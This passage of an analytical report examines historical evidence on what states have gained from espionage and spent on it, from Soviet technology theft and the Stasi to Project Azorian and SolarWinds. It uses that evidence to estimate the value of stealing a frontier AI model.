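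The VPK also set aside money for particular items, including more than 20,000 roubles for a document on a gyroscope and more than 1.25 million roubles (over $3.5 million) for an American MK 46 torpedo. These allocations are rare evidence of what a state was prepared to pay for a single secret.

Each year the ministries evaluated what they had received. The VPK sent the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee the totals for documents and samples received, requests satisfied and roubles saved, with copies to the collecting agencies. The agencies fully or partly met about a third of the requests each year, while the list of requests grew by about 15% a year.

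Western governments learned much of this from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated stolen technology. He gave about 4,000 KGB documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. *Duping the Soviets*, an account by Weiss, a White House official who worked on the American response, reports that the documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's network for collecting technology abroad. It also reports that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests. That is at least twice the VPK's annual rate, perhaps because Weiss counted only the KGB's share or added up several years.

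The Americans also learned from the file what technology the Soviets still wanted. Weiss proposed supplying versions that would pass inspection and fail later, and he reports that faulty computer chips reached Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines reached a gas pipeline. He was describing the success of his own idea, so his claims deserve some skepticism. But a buyer of stolen technology has to allow for the chance that the owner has tampered with it, which lowers V, the asset's value to the thief.

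### The savings in roubles, dollars and years

The CIA published its first paper on the subject in April 1982, and the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints it. The CIA claimed that the Soviet bloc had saved hundreds of millions of dollars in research and years of development time. It cited a former Soviet intelligence officer who put the savings at hundreds of millions of roubles. The Defense Department's 1985 update gave much more detail.

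| What the Soviet bloc acquired | Who made the claim | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|
| All items the VPK counted, 1976–80 | U.S. Department of Defense | 1.4 billion roubles |
| Some of the items from 1980 | U.S. Department of Defense | 400 million roubles ($640 million) |
| Documents on the F-18 fighter's radar | U.S. Department of Defense | 35 million roubles ($55 million) and five years |
| A machine for testing memory chips | U.S. Department of Defense | Several hundred person-years of work |
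| Radar and missile reports from William Bell | CIA | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| The same reports from William Bell | U.S. Department of Defense | Several tens of millions of roubles and about five years |

The rouble figures are the ministries' own and show what a research project would have cost without the stolen material, mostly in salaries and bonuses and sometimes in tests that designers could skip. They leave out buildings and equipment. The ministries also counted each saving only in the year the technology arrived, so a fibreglass process for submarine air tanks that saved 20 million roubles a year, for example, added only 20 million to the total.

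The VPK counted savings of 1.4 billion roubles over the five years, but it reserved about half a billion roubles a year, or 2.5 billion in total, for buying Western documents and equipment. It probably did not spend the whole reserve. If it spent a third, in line with the share of requests met, the programme saved about 1.7 roubles for every rouble spent, not counting pay for the thousands of officers who collected the material. The two totals can be compared only in roubles, because the department converted the reserve at about $2.80 a rouble and the savings at about $1.60.

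The savings also exclude the military value of the technology. Bell, a radar engineer, sold more than 20 classified reports to a Polish intelligence officer for $110,000. Those reports could help the Soviet bloc build similar weapons, which would save research costs, and defeat the American ones, which could be worth far more in a war.

The department estimated that stolen documents could cut two years from a research project at an advanced stage and five from one at an early stage. But the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that research stages had disappeared or become significantly shorter in only 27% of the roughly 5,000 projects that benefited each year. The department also judged that the Soviets still took about as long to field an advanced weapon, so the main benefit of theft was better weapons.

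### Reasons to exaggerate

The officials who reported the savings had several reasons to inflate them. The ministries were grading technology they had requested and wanted more of. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, they also had to report regularly on how well they were absorbing it, so a ministry that had wasted an expensive acquisition would have had to admit it. The KGB and the GRU competed for the same work, and the former officer in the CIA's 1982 paper described the praise they received for it.

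The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important, but it still considered the totals conservative. Managers could exaggerate individual savings while the rules left out most of the benefits, and outsiders can't tell which error was larger. Pentagon officials refused to say how they had obtained the figures, but Vetrov, who supplied summaries of the KGB's results, is a likely source.

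American officials also had a reason to give high estimates. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the West was subsidising the Soviet military buildup, and his department wanted tighter export controls. In 1986 the department claimed that the illegal exports it had blocked in one year might have saved the Soviet military as much as $12 billion over a decade, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *East bloc illegally tried to acquire critical Western technology*. Converted to dollars, the 1.4 billion roubles that the ministries reported for 1976–80 is less than a fifth of that.

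The two estimates for Bell show how much such claims can vary. The lower one, several tens of millions of roubles, is roughly $50 million to $150 million at $1.60 a rouble, well below the CIA's hundreds of millions of dollars. It appeared three years later, after the government had learned more about Soviet accounting. Even $50 million is about 450 times what Bell received.

### The East German database

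Economists have since measured the benefit of espionage without relying on officials' claims. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses the database of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. The database lists 189,725 scientific and technical reports from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, with dates, sources and keywords. The study matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors where possible, and so assigned about 152,000 reports to at least one sector. Two-thirds of those concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

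They then compared total factor productivity in the two Germanies. This is the output that remains unexplained after allowing for the number of workers and the amount of machinery. Their main equation is, in simplified form:

change in West Germany's lead over the next three years = ρ × (reports in the past three years ÷ sector's output) + other factors

The estimate of ρ was −0.049, and a negative value means that East Germany caught up faster in sectors about which it had received more reports. The estimate accounts for patents, the size of the initial lead, lasting differences between sectors and events that affected all sectors in the same year. A sector with a fairly typical increase in espionage, 1.4 extra reports per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by about 6.9 percentage points more than it otherwise would have.

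However, the Stasi chose where to spy. If it had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, the main equation would have overstated the effect of spying. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson made one estimate using only reports from informants who were already in place at the start of the period, and another using cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the main equation. Glitz and Meyersson also found that the reports did not predict changes in West Germany's lead over other developed countries, which had no access to the reports.

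The size of the overall benefit is much less certain than its direction. In the 2017 paper, West Germany's average productivity lead in 1989 was 189%, and it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. If a lead of 189% means that the West was 2.89 times as productive, espionage raised East Germany's relative productivity by only about 2%. ITIF (2020), an American policy research group, cites another 2017 version in which productivity would have been 10.3% lower without espionage. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the paper as published by Glitz and Meyersson (2020), raises that figure to 13.3%. The versions may differ because they average the sectors differently.

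### What the Stasi got for its money

In the version ITIF cites, a programme costing €11 million produced €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. The New Zealand Initiative's *The economics of cheating* gives a similar ratio in Deutsche Marks, with benefits of 7.3 billion in 1988 and an annual budget of 13.5 million. The ratio therefore compares one year's benefits with one year's spending, although the benefits came from reports collected over two decades.

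The cost estimate is probably too low as well. The department that collected scientific intelligence had about 260 full-time staff in 1988, so €11 million comes to about €42,000 per person, with nothing left for informants. That figure also leaves out what East German companies spent on turning documents into products. If the true cost was ten times higher, the return would still be about 50 to 1. If the productivity gain was 2% instead of 10.3%, and the benefits shrank in proportion, the return would be about 100 to 1 on the original budget. Under both assumptions, it would be about 10 to 1.

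The Soviet return of 1.7 to 1 is much lower than these figures, but the two are not directly comparable. The Soviet ministries counted research salaries saved in a single year, while Glitz and Meyersson estimated the extra output of whole industries. An analyst who uses a historical return needs to know which benefits it counts.

More spending might also not have earned the same high average return. Glitz and Meyersson found that a small number of high-quality reports produced most of the gain. Half the informants delivered four reports or fewer, while the most productive one, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344. Soviet ministries similarly judged only 5% to 10% of the requests met in 1976–80 to be most significant for military research.

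East Germany's programme cost about 0.2% of its annual benefit. At that rate, a state would spend only $1.5 million to steal a model that would cost $800 million to rebuild. This is a poor forecast, because the Stasi's spending depended on how many useful people it could recruit, and a government might spend far more on a single target. But the East German case shows that a state with cheap access can spend far less than the break-even budget.

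### Copying and falling behind

Thieves still need the skill to use what they take. East Germany gained most from espionage in sectors that were already close to West Germany's level. The spying also displaced some of East Germany's own research, which Glitz and Meyersson measured by counting patents.

Computers are the strongest evidence that theft may not close a technology gap. From 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies built the Ryad series, patterned on IBM's 360 and 370 machines. The CIA judged that following IBM's designs removed many of the risks of designing a new range and saved a great deal of labour. Yet Weiss put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at more than a decade in the early 1970s, and Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, later put it at 15 years.

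A copier can't start until the original exists, and stealing it takes time. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The Stasi obtained the technology 22 months later, in September 1988, but met only part of the request. Copying also became harder as chips improved. The Soviets had copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they imitated its part number, but the U.S. Department of Defense predicted in 1985 that newer chips, with hundreds of thousands of connections, would take so long to copy that the gap with the West would widen.

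Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, argues that the agency's technical espionage ultimately failed because the secrecy it required clashed with the openness that science needs, and that East Germany's own innovation suffered as money went into stealing technology. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017) similarly argues that stolen technology often led the Soviet Union to dead ends.

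But the lag alone doesn't prove that copying caused it. Soviet industry also suffered from weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and isolation from the West, and some copies worked well, including the copy of a Rolls-Royce jet engine that powered the MiG-15 fighter. West Germany's productivity lead over East Germany in electronics was 416% in 1989, and Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have been 562% without espionage. Their data end with the East German state, so they can't show whether decades more of neglected research would have outweighed the gains from espionage.

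### The bomb and the value of time

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Its spies on the American project included the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and in 2019 historians identified a fourth spy at the Los Alamos laboratory, Oscar Seborer (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on a commercial site, reports that historians credit espionage with saving the Soviets one to two years.

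Espionage saved the Soviets less time than the bomb's early arrival suggested. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, one group of American experts in 1946 expected a Soviet bomb around 1951, while the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. Shortly before the 1949 test, the CIA's most probable date was mid-1953. Measured against that forecast, the spies would seem to have saved almost four years. If the historians are right, at least half of that gap existed because Americans underestimated what Soviet scientists could do by themselves. Estimates of how far a stolen model would advance China or another state can be wrong for the same reason, if they underestimate its own developers.

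Soviet physicists still had to do much of the work. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, explains that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not reveal his sources to his colleagues. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings, and they investigated these independently. Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American project in 1945 but felt no urgency to speed up their own, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, had doubts. The stolen information was valuable only once the leadership provided the people, uranium and factories to use it.

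A government determined to have the bomb cared more about getting it sooner than about saving money. The US monopoly on the bomb lasted 49 months. Without espionage it would have lasted 61 to 73 months, so the spies shortened it by between a fifth and a third. Adding up the research salaries that Kurchatov's team avoided, as the VPK later did for radar, would barely explain why Stalin wanted the secrets.

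An estimate of what a theft is worth to a state should therefore start with the time it saves, then consider what the government would give up for that time. The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier suggests that stealing a newly released AI model would save about three to seven months, compared with the one to two years that spies saved the Soviet bomb program. For the two thefts to have the same total value, each month saved on AI would have to be worth about two to eight times as much to a government as each month saved on the bomb.

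## National totals for losses from intellectual property theft

The best-known American estimates of losses from stolen intellectual property (IP) reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Most of them start with the size of the whole economy or the value of all fake goods, whereas the Soviet ministries counted their savings one research project at a time. These estimates are a poor check on the value of a stolen AI model. Most of the largest one, for example, is based on an analogy with crimes such as corruption and drug trafficking.

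### The totals and what they cover

The IP Commission, an independent American group led by retired admiral Dennis Blair and former ambassador to China Jon Huntsman, published a total in 2013 and later updated it (IP Commission 2017). Passman's *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft* (2014), Senate testimony by the head of the non-profit CREATe.org, includes a report on trade secrets that CREATe wrote with the accounting firm PwC. *Net Losses* (2014), which the Washington research institute CSIS produced with the security company McAfee, covers cybercrime around the world. The White House Council of Economic Advisers published its own estimate in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018).

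| Source | Annual loss | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP Commission, 2013 | Over $300 billion | Theft of American IP of all kinds | The members' judgement after reading other studies |
| CREATe and PwC, in Passman | 1% to 3% of GDP | Trade secrets in the United States and other rich countries | Comparison with research spending and seven kinds of crime |
| CSIS and McAfee | $375 billion to $575 billion | Cybercrime worldwide | Extrapolation from incomplete data |
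| IP Commission, 2017 | $225 billion to $600 billion | Counterfeit goods, pirated software and trade secrets | Sum of three estimates |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $57 billion to $109 billion, in 2016 | Malicious cyber activity against the United States | Mostly changes in share prices |

The two cybercrime totals include more than stolen secrets. In *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a paper for the Canadian research institute CIGI, Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021) note that the CSIS figure includes financial crime and the cost of recovering from breaches. It leaves out secrets that employees carry to new jobs, which they consider the main way secrets leak. The White House figure, 0.31% to 0.58% of American GDP (Insurance Journal, 2018), also includes attacks that knock services offline and thefts of financial data, according to *Cyberattacks are costly, and things could get worse* (2018).

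According to SecureWorld News (2018), the White House economists worked mostly from share prices. If a company worth $10 billion loses 1% of its market value when news of a breach comes out, they would estimate the loss at $100 million. This has an advantage over asking the victim, because investors have money at stake when they judge the damage. But an undiscovered theft doesn't affect the share price, and some of the fall may reflect fines and angry customers. The method also doesn't measure what the thief gained.

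US government estimates differ widely. In November 2015, William Evanina, a senior counterintelligence official, said that economic espionage through hacking cost the country $400 billion a year. The White House estimate for 2016 is between a seventh and just over a quarter of that, even though it covers far more kinds of attack. The IP Commission wrote in 2017 that it had found "no evidence that casts doubt" on Evanina's figure.

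### How other crimes became a headline figure

The IP Commission's 2017 total consists of $29–41 billion for counterfeit goods, $18 billion for pirated software and $180–540 billion for trade secrets. Trade secrets make up 79% of the low total and 90% of the high one. The Commission calculated the trade secret figures as 1% and 3% of America's GDP, which was about $18 trillion.

Those percentages come from the CREATe and PwC report, which uses proxies because nobody has enough data to measure trade secret theft directly. The report treats research and development (R&D) spending as a rough guide to the value of secrets, and seven kinds of crime as comparable to trade secret theft because they are also hidden, under-reported and often committed by the same sorts of people. The last column of the table converts each share of GDP to dollars for an $18 trillion economy.

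| Proxy | Estimated size | Share of GDP | Share of $18 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by employees and managers | $3.5 trillion | 5% (world) | $900 billion |
| Illicit money leaving developing countries | $947 billion | 3.7% (55 countries) | $666 billion |
| Tax evasion | $450 billion | 3.25% (US) | $585 billion |
| Corruption | $1 trillion | 2.9% (world) | $522 billion |
| R&D spending | $414 billion | 2.7% (US) | $486 billion |
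| Black markets | $1.8 trillion | 2.5% (world) | $450 billion |
| Drug trafficking | $193 billion | 1.4% (US) | $252 billion |
| Software piracy | $64 billion | 0.1% (world) | $18 billion |

CREATe and PwC wrote that most of these measures fall between 1% and 3%. Only four of the eight do, and one of those four is R&D spending, which is not a measure of crime. If they had used the full range of the eight measures, the Commission's estimate for trade secrets would have run from $18 billion to $900 billion. The inputs also vary widely in quality. The black market figure, for example, comes from a crowd-sourced website.

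The similarities that CREATe and PwC list are good reasons to think that all these crimes are hard to measure, but not that they are the same size. Ciuriak and Ptashkina also object that a loss of 1% to 3% of GDP implies that thieves take more secrets each year than companies develop. CREATe and PwC cite estimates that a dollar of R&D eventually produces $16 to $69 of economic activity, which weakens this objection because new secrets could be worth much more than they cost to develop. But R&D spending still gives no information about what share of the secrets thieves take.

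### Older figures that people still repeat

The IP Commission's 2013 total is based on even less calculation. The report's chapter on measurement lists studies of counterfeit goods, pirated software and other losses, which cover different countries and years, but doesn't add them up. It gives a total of "hundreds of billions" of dollars and says this is about the value of American exports to Asia, then over $300 billion. The report calls the exact figure "unknowable".

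In 2010, Keith Alexander, then head of the National Security Agency, had arrived at the same $300 billion using a different calculation. Conversable Economist (2013) quotes him as valuing American IP at $5 trillion and saying that about $300 billion of it, or 6%, was stolen over computer networks each year. If the true share were 1%, the annual loss would be $50 billion.

An older claim, common among politicians and lobbyists from 2004 to 2008, was that IP theft cost the United States $200 billion to $250 billion a year and 750,000 jobs. Mark Cohen, who handled IP issues at the American embassy in Beijing in those years, thinks the dollar figure probably came from estimates of world trade in fake goods by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (*The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber*, China IPR, 2019). The OECD put fakes at 5% of world trade in 1998 and cut that to 1.95% in 2007,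 but a congressman was still saying "almost 10 percent" at about that time. Cohen had used the $250 billion figure himself to argue that an official with such a large problem deserved a higher diplomatic rank.

Estimates of China's share have a similar weakness. Goods from China and Hong Kong made up 87% of the counterfeits that American customs officers seized in 2015. Cohen points out that seizures don't show where the world's fakes are made and don't cover trade secrets. He adds that if seizures set American priorities, the main concerns with China would be clothing, watches and shoes.

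### Critics and defenders

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed estimates of losses from counterfeiting and piracy. It could not substantiate three widely quoted figures credited to the FBI, the customs service and the Federal Trade Commission, because it found no underlying studies. It also concluded that it could not produce a sound estimate of its own. In 2013 testimony, GAO reported that most experts thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to quantify the effect on the whole economy. CREATe and PwC quote the 2010 review in their report as a reason for using proxies.

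Company surveys also give uncertain national totals. In a 2011 study, the US International Trade Commission estimated 2009 losses from Chinese infringement at $48.2 billion, but the range was wide, from $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion, because many firms could not calculate their losses. The IP Commission warned against extrapolating from surveys, since losses vary greatly even between companies in the same industry.

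A single survey answer can produce most of a national total. Suppose 1,000 companies respond to a survey meant to represent five million, so each response stands for 5,000 companies. If 999 of them report losses of $1,000, they add about $5 billion to the total. If the last one reports $20 million, it adds $100 billion. Losses from theft are probably concentrated in a few companies, so an analyst can't just throw out the large answer. But if that company exaggerated, or included the cost of a new security system, about 95% of the total comes from a wrong answer.

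Defenders of these totals say that a rough figure is better than none. Passman told the senators that "whatever the exact number", the problem was massive. The IP Commission argues that published estimates tend to be too low because companies hide thefts or never notice them. Its own totals also leave out most patent infringement. Cohen criticises the totals but thinks they help to show a real injury that is otherwise hard to calculate. He lists other omissions, including unpaid licence fees and technology that companies hand over under pressure. GAO also considers the problem sizeable.

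A rough figure may be enough to justify a new law if its order of magnitude is right, but for trade secrets even that is in doubt. Ciuriak and Ptashkina prefer to compare trade secret theft with "shrinkage", the 1.62% of stock that American shops lose to shoplifters, dishonest staff and suppliers. Applying that rate to the $129 billion that foreigners paid American companies to use their IP in 2019 gives about $2 billion, roughly 1% of the IP Commission's lowest figure for trade secrets, $180 billion. They also note that American courts award about $100 million a year for trade secret theft, so if the true loss were $180 billion, victims would be recovering less than 0.1% of it.

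The $2 billion could easily be too low. The $407 million left after the appeal in Motorola's case equals about four years of awards at the average rate, so the average depends heavily on which cases it includes. Thefts for foreign governments rarely lead to awards. More importantly for AI, payments for licensed technology leave out secrets that a company refuses to license to anyone, such as the weights of its best model. Ciuriak and Ptashkina also suggest a ceiling of about $278 billion a year worldwide, which assumes that every country gains as much from espionage as East Germany did. They think this is far too high, because few pairs of countries are as well suited to copying as the two Germanies were. The Commission's high figure for American losses alone is nearly twice as large, although it counts what owners lose, which can exceed what thieves gain.

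### Lost sales, transfers and averages

Stolen goods are usually worth more than the sales their owner lost, because many people who use a cheap copy would never have bought the original. The IP Commission allowed for this by assuming that one fake in five replaced a genuine sale, so it estimated a $29 billion loss from $143 billion of counterfeits. Had it assumed one in twenty, the estimate would have been $7 billion. GAO warns that such assumptions have "enormous impacts" on the result. The $143 billion also includes some goods twice, because it is the sum of all fakes entering the United States and all fake American goods sold worldwide, including in the United States.

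The same correction applies to a stolen AI model. Suppose criminals use a stolen copy for work that would have cost $10 million at the developer's prices, and they would have paid for only a fifth of that work. The developer has lost $2 million in sales. If it would have spent half of that on running the model, it has lost $1 million in profit.

If a foreign rival uses a developer's stolen recipe to take $30 million of the developer's profit, the developer's country is $30 million poorer and the rival's is $30 million richer. A national total can reasonably count that as a loss, but a worldwide total can't. According to Ciuriak and Ptashkina, the East German reports raised living standards in the East with little harm to the West because the two economies hardly competed. Theft harms everyone else in other ways, such as by leading companies to abandon research because they expect to lose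 the results.

Dividing a national total by the number of thefts doesn't give the price of an average secret. The $180 billion total is an assumed 1% of GDP, not a sum of losses from individual thefts, and nobody knows how many thefts there are. American companies file about 1,400 trade secret cases a year, and dividing $180 billion by 1,400 gives $129 million, which looks plausible for an important AI secret. If there were a hundred thefts for every case filed, the average would be $1.3 million.

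### Using these figures for one AI asset

National totals are too coarse to show even a very large AI theft. Adding the full $0.8 billion cost of rebuilding Grok 4 to the Commission's low total would raise it by about a third of one percent. The newest total uses data from 2016, seven years before GPT-4. Applying the trade secret estimate's 1% to 3% to a $30 trillion economy would update it to $300 billion to $900 billion, but the increase would come entirely from economic growth.

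People have been quicker to apply the term "IP theft" to AI than to estimate the losses in dollars. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, written by people building a secure communications product, describes distillation as automated IP theft but gives no dollar figure. Anthropic's accusations and the three agencies' advisory give the scale in exchanges and tokens, which are more useful to an estimator because anyone can multiply them by a price.

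CREATe and PwC consider the national estimate a guide for policy and "less relevant to individual companies". They advise a company to list its secrets, estimate how much future revenue and profit it would lose if each were stolen, and judge the harm to its reputation separately. Their report also gives values for individual thefts. One couple stole hybrid-car secrets worth $40 million and meant to sell them to a Chinese competitor. An employee of a futures exchange took more than 10,000 files of source code for its trading system, which prosecutors valued at $50 million to $100 million. These values are probably closer to the owners' costs or losses than to what a buyer would have paid, but they are for specific secrets and are in the same range as the $70 million to $145 million that Motorola's technology was worth to Hytera.

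## What major espionage operations have cost

An attack budget depends on what the operation costs as well as what the stolen asset is worth. Courts have to put a figure on stolen secrets, but intelligence services don't have to publish what they spent stealing them. Apart from the sums that Soviet planners set aside for particular items and a few known payments to agents, outsiders have to estimate costs from agency budgets, staff counts and leaked contracts. The few known operation costs range from $15,000 for access to a police website to more than $2 billion for part of a sunken submarine.

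### Why the prices are secret

The CIA explained in court why it kept its spending secret after a journalist and the Military Audit Project sued for records of the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024) quotes the sworn statements. Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, said in 1978 that knowing the amounts spent would let a foreign service deduce how advanced American methods were and how much the United States cared about particular targets. Thomas Yale, the finance director, said the agency paid contractors through intermediaries, so anyone who traced one payment might uncover other operations. The Independent quotes a similar explanation for keeping the intelligence budget secret in 2013.

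Turner's argument also explains why the missing prices would be so useful. They would show how much a government wanted each target, which is what anyone estimating its attack budget is trying to find out.

### Agency budgets and staff counts

In August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of a secret summary of that year's American intelligence budget, which the former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The leak revealed how the $52.6 billion total was divided. The total itself was already public because the government had released it every year since 2007, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Edward Snowden leaks again*. The government's total for 2024 was $76.5 billion, only about 8% higher after inflation.

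According to Security Magazine, $4.3 billion of the 2013 budget was for cyber operations. The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013) reports from the same leak that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and that a $652 million project called GENIE put hidden software on tens of thousands of foreign machines every year.

RAND uses the 231 operations and several other totals to show how much states invest in hacking.

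| What the figure covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies' cyber operations, 2013 | $4.3 billion | Leaked budget |
| GENIE | $652 million | Leaked budget |
| US military cyber operations, 2020 | At least $3.7 billion, plus $2.6 billion for training | Press article on a budget request |
| North Korea's cyber operations | $400 million to $800 million | Press interview with a defector |
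| China's hackers | More than 175,000 people | Remark by the director of the FBI |

The last three rows are weaker evidence than the first two. RAND describes the $3.7 billion as money the Defense Department had allocated, but the March 2019 article it cites covers the department's budget request. The North Korean figure comes from a defector who told the BBC in 2015 that 10% to 20% of the military budget goes to hacking. Converting China's staff count into a budget requires assuming a cost per person. The 175,000 hackers would cost $3.5 billion a year at $20,000 each, or $8.75 billion at $50,000 each.

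GENIE's $652 million budget divided by 231 operations gives a rough average of $2.8 million each, and the full $4.3 billion divided by 231 gives $19 million. The $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation falls within this range. But the $4.3 billion is for a different year from the 231 operations, and it may include spending on work that nobody would count as an operation. The 231 operations also seem to include both theft and sabotage.

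The cost per machine is much lower. The NSA expected GENIE to control at least 85,000 pieces of hidden software by the end of 2013, up from about 21,000 in 2008. If the $652 million was one year's budget, each piece cost about $7,700 a year. This average includes many poorly protected machines, so it is little help in estimating the cost of getting into a company that expects an attack.

### A submarine and a cipher company

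The best-documented single operation is Project Azorian, the CIA's attempt to raise the Soviet submarine K-129, mainly for its code equipment. A State Department official recalled in an interview for ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats, that the CIA first presented the project as a $28 million research programme and that it ended up costing $300 million to $400 million. The submarine had sunk in the Pacific in March 1968, in more than 16,500 feet of water, and early estimates gave the project a 10% chance of success.

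*Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) reports that cost overruns nearly ended the project in August 1971. In 1972 several of the most senior defence officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended cancelling it, partly because they thought the submarine was worth less than the CIA believed. President Nixon kept it going. In August 1974 the ship's claw broke during the lift, and most of the submarine fell back to the sea floor. William Colby, then the CIA's director, later wrote that the ship had brought up only about a third of it, without the missiles or the codes.

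The Washington Post put the cost at $350 million in 1975, which Bennett converts to more than $2 billion in 2024 dollars. Aid and colleagues mention reports of up to $500 million in 1974 dollars, or about $3.2 billion. The CIA removed everything about the overruns from the project history it released in 2010, so neither figure is official.

At a 10% chance of success, spending $350 million was justified only if the submarine was worth at least $3.5 billion, or about $20 billion today. The CIA didn't need to value it that highly to go ahead. When it estimated the odds at 10%, it probably expected a much lower cost, and if that cost was $28 million, the submarine had to be worth only $280 million. At each later review, officials had to compare the remaining cost with odds that had presumably improved. The final cost of a long project therefore doesn't show what the attacker was willing to pay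 at the start.

The Crypto AG operation cost far less and probably yielded far more. In 2020 the Washington Post reported, from classified histories, that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the Swiss company in 1970 for $5.75 million (about $46 million in 2024 dollars) and used it to sell governments cipher machines whose codes the agencies could break. The CIA bought out the German share in 1993 for $17 million (about $37 million in 2024 dollars). The company also made money from its customers, so the net cost may have been close to zero or even negative.

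### Stuxnet and SolarWinds

Nobody has published the cost of Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet was sabotage, not theft, but the attackers still had to get into a closely guarded network. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers worked on the program for about six months, besides managers and testers. At an assumed $200,000 per person per year, the core developers would have cost $0.5 million to $1 million. The whole operation must have cost much more, because the attackers also needed detailed intelligence about the plant. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States had tested the program on replica centrifuges.

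In the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in December 2020, hackers put malicious code into an update of widely used network software. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on television that the company believed more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. At $200,000 each, a year of their work would cost $200 million, though Russian salaries are probably lower and outsiders don't know how long each engineer spent on it. Smith's figure is also uncertain, because he didn't explain how Microsoft arrived at it, and the company, as one of the victims, had a reason to describe the attackers as formidable.

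According to the White House, the hackers broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Dividing $200 million among those victims gives about $1.8 million each.

### A contractor's price list

Prices from China are much lower. In February 2024 somebody posted online more than 500 documents that appear to come from i-Soon, a Shanghai security company. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes them as evidence that Chinese agencies increasingly hire private firms for spying abroad. Dakota Cary, an analyst, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that most of i-Soon's work was for the Ministry of Public Security. He found a list of data taken from victims, including 14 governments.

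The documents show that i-Soon charged $55,000 to hack Vietnam's economy ministry. Dark Reading reports prices of $15,000 for access to the private website of Vietnam's traffic police and up to $278,000 for some kinds of personal information from social media. Contracts with Chinese city police departments ranged from about $1,400 to $800,000, according to CPO Magazine.

These figures are i-Soon's prices, not its costs. The company may have lost money on some contracts, and it may have sold the same data more than once. Cary thinks the low prices reflect supply, which fits Krebs on Security's description of a highly competitive industry. The quality of the work was also uneven. Star Tribune reports that i-Soon offered software for spreading disinformation on X for $100,000 while noting internally that it was "under maintenance". Frontier AI companies are probably harder to break into than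 a Vietnamese ministry, so $55,000 is a poor estimate of what that would cost.

The table compares these operations with RAND's tiers. The amounts are in 2024 dollars, and the two staff estimates use the assumed $200,000 per person per year.

| Operation | Reported figure | In 2024 dollars | Tier that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Azorian, 1969–74 | $350 million to $500 million | $2 billion to $3.2 billion | Above OC5 |
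| Purchase of Crypto AG, 1970 | $5.75 million | $46 million | Between OC4 and OC5 |
| Purchase of the German share, 1993 | $17 million | $37 million | Between OC4 and OC5 |
| Stuxnet, core developers only | 5 to 10 people for six months | $0.5 million to $1 million | OC3, but OC4 or OC5 for the whole operation |
| SolarWinds | More than 1,000 engineers | $200 million for one year | OC5 |
| i-Soon, Vietnam's economy ministry | $55,000 | About $55,000 | OC3 |
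| i-Soon, Vietnam's traffic police | $15,000 | About $15,000 | Just above OC2 |

An operation's budget and staff can place it in different RAND tiers. SolarWinds matches OC5's 1,000 people but would have used only a fifth of that tier's $1 billion budget. A contractor's $55,000 job falls in OC3 by price, but RAND defines that tier by ten experienced professionals working for several months, who would cost far more.

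### Marginal and full cost

RAND's budgets cover only the operation itself, but some figures in the table include standing costs. The Azorian figure is close to a marginal cost because the CIA had to build a ship that could lift a submarine. The SolarWinds figure is closer to a full cost. Most of the engineers were probably already on the payroll, so the operation may have added much less than $200 million to Russia's spending.

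RAND cautions that one more attack adds much less to an established state's spending than the attack's full cost, and what is known about the NSA's budget fits this. According to East Idaho News' *Classified US Intelligence 'Black Budget' Revealed* (2013), the agency spent $5.2 billion on management, facilities and support and $5.6 billion on collecting, processing and analysing data. It would have to pay much of the first sum, and many of the salaries in the second, whether or not it attacked one more target.

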